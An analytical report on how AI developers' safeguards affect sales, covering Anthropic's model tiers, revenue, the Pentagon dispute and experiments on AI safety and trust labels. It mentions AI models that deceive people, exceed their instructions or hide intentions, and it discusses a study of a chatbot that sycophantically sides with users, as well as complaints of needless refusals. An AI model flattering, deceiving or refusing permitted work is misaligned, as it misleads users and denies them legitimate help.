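Verification programs reduce the conflict between safety and sales but don't end it. The seller still loses a sale whenever an honest laboratory gives up on the application, and any impostor who passes is a danger. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, so a German vaccine maker, for example, could not have bought it even if its research was harmless. The verification programs have expanded since then.

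Anthropic also restricts what customers can do with a model instead of which customers can use it. According to Pogorelec, businesses on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity program, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks the fixes.

Selling two versions of the same model gives a rare chance to measure how much safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. The safeguards presumably account for the difference of about 5 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%, so Fable kept most of its lead over that rival. The same drop would have put a developer with a 3-point lead behind its rival.

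Monitoring for misuse also conflicts with customers' demand for zero data retention. Anthropic's response is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls and by default leaves human review to the customer. Anthropic began offering it in phases in the fall of 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so the company met the commercial demand before the replacement safeguard was in place. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that addressing customers' concerns in this way while offering a more intelligent model could become the new standard approach to releases.

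### Whether looser safeguards attract buyers

If safeguards drive many customers away, products with fewer safeguards should gain customers. Grok's user numbers would be hard to interpret as a test of this. xAI launched the assistant in 2023 with a promise to answer questions that other systems reject, but it also promotes Grok through the social network X, and people may choose it for its price or its access to posts there. The number of Mythos customers is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how many Anthropic approves as well as on how many want the looser version.

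User complaints give indirect evidence of whether safety measures reduce sales. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) analyzed 17,012 app-store reviews of six assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, from September 2025 to May 2026. Negative reviews were concentrated in advertising (91% of reviews on the topic were negative), logging in (89%), unreliable servers (83%) and subscription prices (73%). Refusals were not among these topics. Claude had the highest share of negative reviews, at 47.7%, along with a core of enthusiasts, but that share includes complaints about price and outages as well as caution.

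These reviews predate Fable 5 and its much broader filters. They also come from phone users, few of whom do specialist work such as protein design, and people who left for a less restricted assistant may never have written a review. Business customers do complain about safeguards. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 was meant to address customer feedback about safeguards, price and data retention. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the quarter when Fable 5's filters were at their clumsiest. It might have grown faster with better filters, but most buyers evidently did not see them as a reason to leave.

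### Which safeguards can survive competition

A company can afford to keep a safeguard if few paying customers notice it, or if its drawbacks are small compared with the ordinary differences between rival products. Two-stage filters easily meet this test, since a 1% computing cost and one wrong refusal in 2,000 requests matter little compared with a 20% price cut. Removing dangerous material from the training data, as the Chinese company Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, adds nothing to the cost of each answer, although it leaves honest security testers with a weaker tool. Vetting probably meets the test too, at least while the fields that need it bring in a small share of revenue.

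Companies can afford broad filters only for a while. Anthropic could block nearly all of biology because Fable 5 was its strongest public model and most of its customers wanted it for other work. It still narrowed the filter within two months. The same filter would have been ruinous from the start for a company that sells mainly to drug developers.

Long delays, cancelled models and paused training are the hardest measures to sustain, because they withhold the whole product from every customer, and a rival can win those customers. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a smaller developer with one model and a year's cash might not have had that choice. The cheap safeguards mostly stop outsiders from misusing a model, while a developer often needs the expensive ones when the model itself deceives people or exceeds its instructions. Competition is therefore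 likely to weaken protection against loss of control sooner than protection against misuse.

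## What Anthropic's sales show about safety branding

Anthropic has kept several costly safeguards and its revenue has still grown fourteenfold in a year, which makes it the largest available test of whether a safety brand sells. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). A year earlier it took in $1.16 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's share prospectus.

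In the prospectus, Anthropic refers to customers drawn by its "safety-focused positioning" and warns that its precautions could slow its progress on capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company. If so, Anthropic expects safety to appeal more to customers than to shareholders. A seller's account of its own appeal is weak evidence, and the revenue breakdown is more informative.

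### Who pays Anthropic

About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, or $13.06 billion, came from customers who pay by use. Subscriptions brought in the other $3.22 billion, but some of those are company plans, so individual subscribers supplied less than a fifth of the total. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic's revenue therefore depends more on those five customers' opinion of the company than on the opinions of all its individual subscribers.

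The heaviest spending is on coding. Business users who don't use Claude for coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, as Rijo noted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). The top 5% of business users who work with Claude Code spend about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month.

Existing customers also account for much of the growth. Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention, which excludes individual subscribers, was about 900% at the end of September. Customers Anthropic had a year earlier were therefore spending about nine times as much. A safety brand might explain why a bank chose Claude, and it might help the bank's compliance staff approve more uses. But it can hardly explain most of a ninefold increase in spending, because Anthropic had much the same brand a year earlier.

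Convenience probably matters too. Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from about 11% in 2023. A bank that already rents computers from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill.

Some customers clearly weren't looking for a careful vendor. Anthropic told investors that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Fried notes that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, which means querying a model a huge number of times to train another one. Customers doing this presumably chose Claude for its capability, and Anthropic's safeguards would not cover the models they trained.

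Anthropic's prices also don't show whether customers are paying for its safety brand. Fried describes the prices as premium but links them to the quality of Anthropic's models. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, yet this came to less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. A company spending such a small share of its expenses could pay extra for a safety brand, or for a slightly better coding model, without thinking hard about which it was paying for.

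### The Pentagon dispute

A public dispute in February 2026 gives a sharper test of safety branding, because Anthropic's stance became national news within days while its product barely changed. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the department's demands, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

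The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on February 27 the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract the same day. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives figures from the app-data company Sensor Tower for the following days. The percentages in the table are for the US and compare each day with the day before.

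| Day | Events | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, February 27 | Federal ban and supply-chain designation | Downloads +14% | Downloads +37%, daily users +12% |
| Saturday, February 28 | Backlash against OpenAI's deal; Claude reaches first place in Apple's App Store | Uninstalls +295%, downloads −13%, daily users −13% | Downloads +51%, daily users +5% |
| Sunday, March 1 | Claude stays in first place | Downloads −5%, daily users −5% | Daily users +8% |
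| Monday, March 2 | Claude passes ChatGPT in daily downloads for the first time | More than 5,000 one-star reviews | |
| Tuesday, March 3 | Claude in first place for a fourth day | Uninstalls +8% | |

Some of the newcomers paid for subscriptions, and Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on Friday and another 25% on Saturday. The surge was weaker on Android phones. On Monday, Claude ranked fifth in the Google Play store and ChatGPT ranked second, according to Fortune (2026).

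### What a one-day change can show

A rise of 295% means that nearly four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday. Given the timing, OpenAI's deal very likely caused the rise. But the percentage doesn't show how many people left, because the number who delete the app on an ordinary day could be tiny.

Lee compares the 295% rise in uninstalls with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days. That average is a poor baseline. If uninstalls had really grown by 9% a day, they would have multiplied by 13 in a month. Averages of daily percentage changes come out positive even when nothing is growing. For example, if uninstalls go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, the changes are +50% and −33%, which average +8%.

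A more useful figure is that daily ChatGPT uninstalls from Saturday to Tuesday averaged three times their level of the previous 30 days. Suppose that one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day (an invented rate). Tripling this for four days removes an extra 8 users in 1,000, or less than 1%. People who delete the app also haven't necessarily left, since deleting it doesn't cancel a subscription or stop them from using the website.

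Weekends distort the other figures. ChatGPT's 13% drop in daily users is from a Friday to a Saturday, and people presumably use assistants less when they are off work or school. Its daily users were down by only 2% compared with Monday, February 23. Visits to its website on Sunday were 17% lower than on that Monday, but that drop reflects both the boycott and the usual weekend decline. Claude's website visits rose by 6% between the same two days, so its gain was probably larger after allowing for the weekend.

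Comparing percentage growth also favors the smaller company. On Monday, the third day of the boycott, Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%. But Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. At that ratio, ChatGPT added about 18 times as many daily users as Claude did.

Claude's first place in the App Store is also limited evidence. It shows only that more people were downloading Claude than other apps at the time, and a small app can rank first while its rival keeps nearly all of its users.

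### Whether the new users stayed

Claude kept a larger audience after the news coverage faded. Its share of the US market for chatbot apps rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Apptopia also found that half of casual AI users drop off each month. If everyone who joined Claude in the first days of March had been a casual user, about a quarter would have remained two months later, plus a few who came back. Either many of the newcomers became regular users or other people replaced them.

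By mid-April, Claude faced user complaints about poor performance, according to the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026), but it kept this audience.

Longer-run figures are also favorable. The web-traffic company Similarweb estimates that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months later, up from 25%, though more than half still left (Rijo, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, 2026). None of these figures separately tracks the people who joined during the dispute, so they can't show whether people who came in protest stay longer than people who came for help with code.

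By June, ChatGPT's market share had fallen below half for the first time (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4%, Google's Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%, according to Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026). Both rivals had gained share, but Google had not defied the Pentagon, so at least some of ChatGPT's decline had other causes.

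The newcomers' effect on Anthropic's revenue was probably small. In 2025 the company earned $3.80 billion from usage and $0.79 billion from subscriptions. Usage revenue in the first half of 2026 was 3.4 times the total for 2025. If subscriptions had grown at the same rate, they would have brought in about $2.7 billion instead of $3.2 billion. The extra $0.5 billion is 3% of first-half revenue, and only part of that can be due to the dispute, since many people subscribe to write code. This estimate leaves out any businesses that chose Claude because of the dispute. The market-research firm EMARKETER pointed out at the time, in *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, that moving hundreds of employees to a new assistant takes longer than downloading an app.

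### Other reasons for the surge

Claude was rising in the App Store rankings well before the dispute peaked. It ranked 124th on January 28 and, according to Çıtak (2026), rose steadily through February. Anthropic told EMARKETER that Claude was 42nd on February 8 and had been in the top ten nearly every day since. Lee's figures put it outside the top 20 on February 22, so the company's account may be too favorable, but both sources show a large rise before the federal ban.

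Anthropic ran advertisements during the Super Bowl on February 8. They are an obvious explanation for the app's jump from 42nd place right afterward, and one that doesn't involve the Pentagon. But they can't easily explain why downloads jumped again on February 27 and 28, nearly three weeks later.

Publicity could explain that second jump. Millions of people heard about Claude that week, many perhaps for the first time, and some would have tried it whatever the story was about. Gemini's downloads also rose by 9% over the same two days, compared with its usual 2%, although Google had no part in the dispute. General curiosity about assistants, or people leaving ChatGPT for any alternative, would have raised downloads of both apps, whereas interest in Anthropic's safeguards would not have raised Gemini's.

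Politics is harder to separate from safety. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and Axios describes users who said they left ChatGPT partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, donated $25 million to a group that supports Trump. Someone who downloads Claude to spite Trump is responding to Anthropic's stance, but might have done the same if the dispute had been about tariffs rather than safety.

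The terms of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon also suggest that safety alone doesn't explain why users moved from ChatGPT to Claude. According to Axios, the Pentagon agreed to red lines similar to Anthropic's, so Anthropic's written limits on military use were not clearly stricter. Some users accused OpenAI of opportunism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed Anthropic's stand before signing. They may have trusted Anthropic more to keep its word, which is an advantage for a safety brand even when the written promises are similar.

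Good performance is the simplest explanation for Claude's growth over the whole year, and a survey from before the dispute supports it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) recruited AI users in late 2025, mostly from technology forums, and asked how much each of nine reasons had mattered when they adopted each assistant. The 45 Claude users gave high importance to how well it suited their work (3.84 out of 5), the quality of its answers (3.80), its speed (3.76) and word of mouth (3.71). ChatGPT users rated its interface most important (4.06).

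Safety was not among the nine reasons, so the survey cannot show that users were indifferent to it. The closest option, agreement with an assistant's content policy, was the top reason only for users of Grok, whose makers promote it as less restricted. When Awan and colleagues asked an open question about frustrations, 15% of the answers concerned censorship and needless refusals, and these complaints were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude. These enthusiasts brought up safeguards more readily as an annoyance than as an attraction.

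The survey also roughly tested whether Claude's users would pay a premium. 44% of paying Claude users said they would keep their plan if its price rose 25%, the same share as among paying ChatGPT users. With only 18 paying Claude users, the survey could miss a fairly large difference, but it shows no sign of unusual loyalty. And 82% of respondents used at least two assistants, so people can download Claude in protest and keep using ChatGPT.

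### What the dispute had to do with catastrophe

Even if Anthropic won all the new users by opposing mass surveillance and weapons that choose their own targets, that stance addressed only part of catastrophic risk. Such weapons bear on human control over AI, and mass surveillance could help a government keep itself in power. But neither restriction affects whether Claude would help someone make a pathogen, or whether a future model might hide its intentions. The Philadelphia Inquirer saw the dispute as a sign of growing awareness that chatbots may not be capable enough for acts of war, which is a concern about reliability.

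Anthropic's refusal also did little to limit what the Pentagon could do, because the Pentagon had a replacement within hours. Anthropic may deserve some credit for making such terms normal if the military keeps to OpenAI's red lines. Otherwise, customers have rewarded Anthropic for keeping its own product out of military uses that happened anyway.

### What the stance cost

Anthropic lost more than one contract, because the ban covered every federal agency, and the supply-chain designation can deter private companies too. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protections. If a bank chose Claude to satisfy its compliance department, that department might now ask about the designation.

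Courts have disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The company also told investors that its public positions had drawn criticism from influential politicians, and that it could face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). It does not plan to stop speaking out. Prospectuses list even unlikely risks, partly to protect companies from lawsuits, but some of the risks Anthropic listed had already materialized.

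Revenue grew rapidly despite these losses, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. It rose by almost 150% in the quarter after the dispute and by 45% in the next. It would be wrong to attribute the faster growth to the dispute, since most of the revenue came from businesses that pay by use, or the slower growth to the designation.

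Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The summer season may also have contributed. Another suggested cause is a safety measure, Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data, which made Fable harder to sell. The relative quality of Anthropic's models changed between spring and autumn, but its reputation for caution hardly did. That reputation could have raised sales in both quarters, but it can't explain why growth slowed between them.

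### How to isolate the effect of the brand

In other industries, economists have measured how a company's public stance affects its sales. Conway and Boxell (2026), in *Consuming Values*, studied 116 cases of companies taking controversial social positions, using payment-card records that cover about 20% of US consumption. For each company, they estimated what customers would have spent without the stance, based on the company's past sales and on spending at thousands of other companies over the same period. They also used donations to political groups and charities to infer which customers agreed with the stance.

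After widely known stances, customers who agreed spent 19% more at the company in the following month, and customers who disagreed spent 12% less. Both effects faded but were still present a year later. The effect on total revenue depends on the mix of customers:

change in revenue = the sum, over all groups, of (group's share of revenue × share of the group that hears of the stance × response of those who hear)

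Suppose a company takes a stance whose supporters bring in 60% of its revenue and whose opponents bring in 40%, and half of each group hears of it. If the supporters who hear of it spend 20% more and the opponents who hear of it spend 15% less, revenue changes by 0.6 × 0.5 × 20% − 0.4 × 0.5 × 15% = 3%. Conway and Boxell also estimate a 3% gain in the first month for a stance that a quarter of consumers have heard of. In later months, the average effect on total revenue was too small to distinguish from zero. Effects of this size would be valuable to a supermarket but very hard to detect in the revenue of a company that grew fourteenfold.

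The same method could separate the effects of politics and safety on Anthropic's sales. A researcher with card records could compare subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT before and after February 27 among people who donate to Trump's allies and people who donate to his opponents. If Claude gained only among his opponents, partisanship would be the likely reason, while a gain in both groups would suggest that the safeguards themselves attracted customers. It would be hard to estimate how Claude would have done otherwise, because it was already growing fast and very few companies have grown similarly.

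A randomized experiment avoids this difficulty. A seller could offer the same model at the same price to every visitor to its sign-up page and vary only the text beside the offer. One group would see no safety claim, a second would see a claim about data leaks and wrong answers, a third would see a claim about weapons or loss of control, and a fourth would see equally prominent company news unrelated to safety. The fourth group would help show how much of any effect comes from attention alone. The seller would then compare how many people in each group buy and how many still subscribe a year later.

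The groups would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

people, where p is the share who normally buy and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If 5% of visitors normally buy and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 5.5%, each group needs about 30,000 people. A popular assistant could manage this easily with its individual subscribers. It could not do so with its biggest customers, since only about 11,900 organizations paid Anthropic $100,000 or more in the year to September. For those, a researcher would have to ask purchasing departments to choose between contracts that differ in price, capability and safety terms, and then check the answers against what the same departments go on to renew.

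## How safety labels change what buyers choose

Researchers have tested AI product labels that describe accuracy, privacy, certification or a tendency to flatter, but apparently none that describe catastrophic risk. Their experiments show that a label can steer people toward better products when a bad product would hurt them directly. The evidence that general marks of trustworthiness have this effect is much weaker.

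### Why good products can disappear

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained what happens in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, which Americans call "lemons" when they're bad.

Suppose half of the AI assistants on the market are safe and worth $1,000 a year to a buyer, and the other half are lemons worth $200. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $600. If a safe assistant costs $700 a year to provide, its makers lose money at that price and leave the market, even though buyers would have paid up to $1,000 for an assistant they knew was safe. Buyers then realize that only lemons remain, and pay no more than $200.

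A label solves this problem if buyers believe it, because they can then pay up to $1,000 for an assistant that has the label. But even a perfectly accurate label doesn't make a selfish buyer pay more to prevent harm to strangers.

In theory, sellers should label their products voluntarily. The safest seller gains by proving how safe its product is. This lowers the average safety of the products still unlabeled, so the next safest seller gains by doing the same, and so on until only the least safe seller has a reason to stay silent. Economists call this unraveling. It requires disclosure that is cheap and verifiable, and buyers who take silence as a sign of poor safety.

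Unraveling, the process by which sellers all end up voluntarily disclosing their products' quality, often stops partway, according to Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) in *When Life Gives You AI*. Sellers publish flattering numbers and delay or bury the rest, or they make the information too complicated to use. Makers of nutritious foods, for example, tend to label them voluntarily, while makers of less nutritious foods often don't. Mandatory labels do shift demand. An AI developer can similarly advertise a high benchmark score and say little about the model's limitations.

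### Choosing among hidden lemons

Erlei and colleagues built a small market of this kind to see how people cope with it. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. In every round, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15%. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth £0.10.

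Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was only a partial label because a third of the lemons scored as high as the good systems. A final group, with nine lemons in its market, saw a full label that identified every lemon.

Even the partial label can make the market worth using. With six lemons, a participant who picks a system at random earns an average of 13.5 coins a round, less than the 16.5 that the researchers expected people to earn on their own. But four of the six systems with high scores are good, so picking one of those raises the average to 19.5 coins. With nine lemons, only one in four high-scoring systems is good. Picking one of them earns about 10 coins on average, so participants should do better making their own decisions.

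The table compares participants who saw the accuracy score with those who saw only names.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a high scorer is good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions | Change in the odds of picking a lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 | −91% |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 | −60% |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (may be chance) | −55% |

The score changed which systems participants used, but they handed over about as many decisions with the score as without it. If real buyers behave the same way, safety-labeled products will mostly draw customers from unlabeled rivals and attract few people who avoid AI altogether.

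The full label added about three correct answers per ten decisions. Participants who saw it still handed over only 58% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers. The researchers suggest that participants held back because of overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI.

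Prices were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what anyone would pay for a label. Participants also learned after each round whether the answer was right. Buyers of protection against rare events seldom get such feedback, so they depend more on the label.

### Bidding for a privacy label

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) measured willingness to pay in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*. Their 610 participants chose between an ordinary basket of goods worth 20 coins and an AI-personalized one worth 35, which required sharing personal data. Fifty coins were worth $1. In two of the three groups, the data might leak to a pricing algorithm, which would then charge participants 30 coins more for a later purchase. The third group faced the same possible loss through a lottery rather than a leak.

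When participants knew that the chance of the loss was 30%, about half of each group chose personalization. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, 56% of the lottery group still chose it, compared with 42% of people whose preferences might leak and 34% of people whose age, gender and income might leak. People were less likely to choose personalization only when a leak was possible and its odds were vague.

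Participants then bid between 0 and 30 coins for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price from the same range, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. A bid determined whether a person bought the label but not how much they paid, so it was best to bid exactly what the label was worth to them.

No one should have bid more than 15 coins, because the personalized basket was worth only 15 more than the ordinary one. People who had used personalization still bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6. A user who knew the odds and cared only about the average loss would have bid 9 coins (30% of 30), but users who knew the odds bid 17.3.

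Erlei and colleagues seem to overstate the demand for privacy labels when they call it strong. People in the lottery group, who had no leak to fear, bid about as much to escape the lottery, so most of the money was probably for certainty rather than privacy. The average bids were also close to 15 coins, the middle of the permitted range, which is the average we would expect if people had bid at random.

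How participants changed their bids after learning what had happened is better evidence. People whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 to 4 coins, while people who had lost the lottery barely changed theirs. Some buyers apparently value privacy more after they lose it. That could help sell protection against data leaks, which happen often, but a catastrophe would give buyers no comparable chance to learn.

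Evidence from real purchases is mixed. In the field experiments that Erlei and colleagues cite, many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for privacy. *Security Update Labels* (2019), a paper on internet-connected household devices, cites a study in which shoppers paid more at online stores with strict privacy policies, provided the privacy information was prominent and easy to understand.

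### Certificates that changed little

Certificates of general trustworthiness have had less effect on buyers than specific information, such as an accuracy score or a guarantee against leaks. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser at an online bank invest any part of it. One group got an AI adviser with no label. A second got an AI adviser certified by TÜV, a testing organization that Germans know from car inspections. A third got an AI adviser that the bank said it had mathematically proved to work correctly, and a fourth got a certified human adviser.

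| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no label | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically proved | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither label produced a statistically significant change in trust or in the amount invested. The higher median for the proved adviser suggests that people might act on a label without reporting more trust, but the evidence is weak. Individual answers varied so widely that the true effect of the proof on the average investment could be anything from a fall of about €3,000 to a rise of about €12,000. The money was also imaginary, so both trust and investment were self-reported.

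People did feel they understood the proved adviser better than the unlabeled one, although they had learned almost nothing about how it worked. A label that gives buyers this feeling could make them less careful.

Earlier experiments on such labels had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which trust labels increased users' trust in AI and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which they did not. One proposed explanation is that a label adds nothing once a product already seems trustworthy enough. If so, a certificate would help an unknown start-up more than a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 practitioners, who put a lot of weight on the credibility of the label's issuer but disagreed about whether developers should be allowed to certify themselves.

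Which favorable word a label uses seems to matter even less. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, described driver-assistance AI to 478 people using one of those two words. People who read "trustworthy" thought the technology would be slightly easier to use and more benevolent, but were no more likely to say they intended to use it. The study had no comparison group that saw neither word, so it can't show whether the two labels increased that intention equally or had no effect.

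### Warnings that users don't act on

A label can also warn people about a product's faults. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

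- a statement that the chatbot was an AI and not a human
- a warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being

The first banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and their willingness to use it again by 0.15 and 0.11. These effects are small. Even with the largest, 0.18, only about 57% of people who saw no label would trust the chatbot's morals more than the average person who saw the warning.

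Neither warning detectably changed how right people thought they were, or whether they meant to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The data are still compatible with a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right, which would be as large as the effect on trust. But if the warnings were meant to protect users from bad advice, they did so poorly at best, and they made users less likely to come back, so a seller would have little reason to volunteer one.

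### Why words and choices differ

Labels look much more powerful in surveys than in these experiments. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said certification was very important when choosing a financial adviser. In their own experiment, certifying the AI made no clear difference.

One reason is that survey respondents can call certification important without giving anything up, and the question draws their attention to a feature they might never have considered. In a real choice, buyers weigh the label against price, convenience and results. Tausch and colleagues found that telling participants whether the imaginary investment had made or lost money affected their trust far more than the certificates had.

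People may also accept that a warning is true but assume it applies to someone else. A participant in Ibrahim and colleagues' study could easily believe that the chatbot flatters people and still think it had judged his own quarrel fairly. The researchers suggest this as one reason their labels failed. They also suggest that flattery may work on feelings that a written warning doesn't affect.

Disclosure can drive away even the people who ask for it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labels for AI-generated images, describes an experiment on news articles in which readers said they preferred detailed notes on how AI had been used. Those notes led readers to check sources more, but also reduced their trust and their subscriptions. The same paper cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or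 compulsory. If buyers avoid the sellers who disclose most, unraveling can go into reverse, because the most open seller is the first to have a reason to disclose less.

### Labels that benefit other people

In all of these experiments on AI labels, the person reading the label was the one it might protect. A label about catastrophic risk would mostly concern harm to other people, so the closest parallel may be an ethical label on an ordinary product.

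In *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira tested the effect of a fair-trade label on coffee sales in 26 stores of a large US grocery chain. Fair-trade certification is meant to get coffee growers better terms and does not change the taste. The researchers put either a fair-trade label or a generic placebo label on the two most popular coffees, so that any difference in sales would not come merely from having a label. Sales were almost 10% higher with the fair-trade label than with the placebo.

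Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when the researchers raised its price by 8%. But when they raised the price of the cheaper coffee by 9%, its sales fell by 30%, which would cut revenue from it by about 24%. Some shoppers were therefore willing to pay extra to benefit strangers, but many buyers of the cheaper coffee were not.

This experiment is the best evidence that a label about other people's safety could sell AI, because the shoppers were spending their own money and didn't know they were being studied. It suggests that such a label would work best when competing products have similar prices, or among buyers who already pay for a premium product. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because coffee shoppers can picture the grower who gets the extra money, and they pay only a few cents more per bag.

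Some facts about how a product was made don't affect sales. In *Creative destruction* (2026), researchers sold games designed by humans and by AI, and told some buyers who had designed each one. Buyers offered more for the AI games, whether or not they knew that no human had helped make them. Unlike a fair-trade label on coffee, this information didn't promise that anyone specific would be better off.

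### Singapore's chatbot card

In July 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published guidelines for a "chatbot info card", a label that gives the main facts about a chatbot in one place and in plain language. IMDA describes the guidelines as among the first of their kind in the world, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026). The minister who launched them compared the card to a medicine label, according to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'* (2026).

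The card covers four subjects, which IMDA chose after interviewing local users:

- what the chatbot can and cannot do, and who may use it
- how reliable and safe it is
- what happens to the user's data
- how to report a problem

The guidelines are voluntary, but IMDA "strongly" encourages companies to give at least one concrete piece of information on each subject. A warning that the chatbot makes factual errors would count, but "we take safety seriously" would not. When a member of parliament asked about making disclosure compulsory for sensitive uses, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information called the guidelines a "voluntary baseline" and said the government would consider further factors when dealing with specific risks.

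None of the risks that IMDA suggests for the card is catastrophic. The safety part has five categories: harmful or inappropriate content, risks to younger users, emotional dependence, accuracy in professional work, and advice in high-risk areas such as health, law and finance. A company may add other risks, for example by reporting how well the chatbot resists requests for help with weapons, but it can meet every recommendation without doing so. Companies that build a chatbot on someone else's model also don't have to vouch for the model maker's internal safety tests, which are the most likely source of evidence about catastrophic risk.

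The card may also do little to change which chatbot people choose. Companies can use words rather than scores to describe how well their safeguards work, which makes two cards hard to compare. Most people will probably first see the card after they have picked a chatbot and opened it, although a careful parent could look it up earlier. The guidelines don't cover tools that a company uses only internally, such as an assistant for a bank's programmers. Like a medicine label, the card seems better suited to helping people use a product safely than choose one.

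### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a label about catastrophic risk changes which AI product people buy. Two registered studies use a suitable method, in which people choose repeatedly between assistants whose features vary at random. But neither registration lists catastrophic risk as one of those features.

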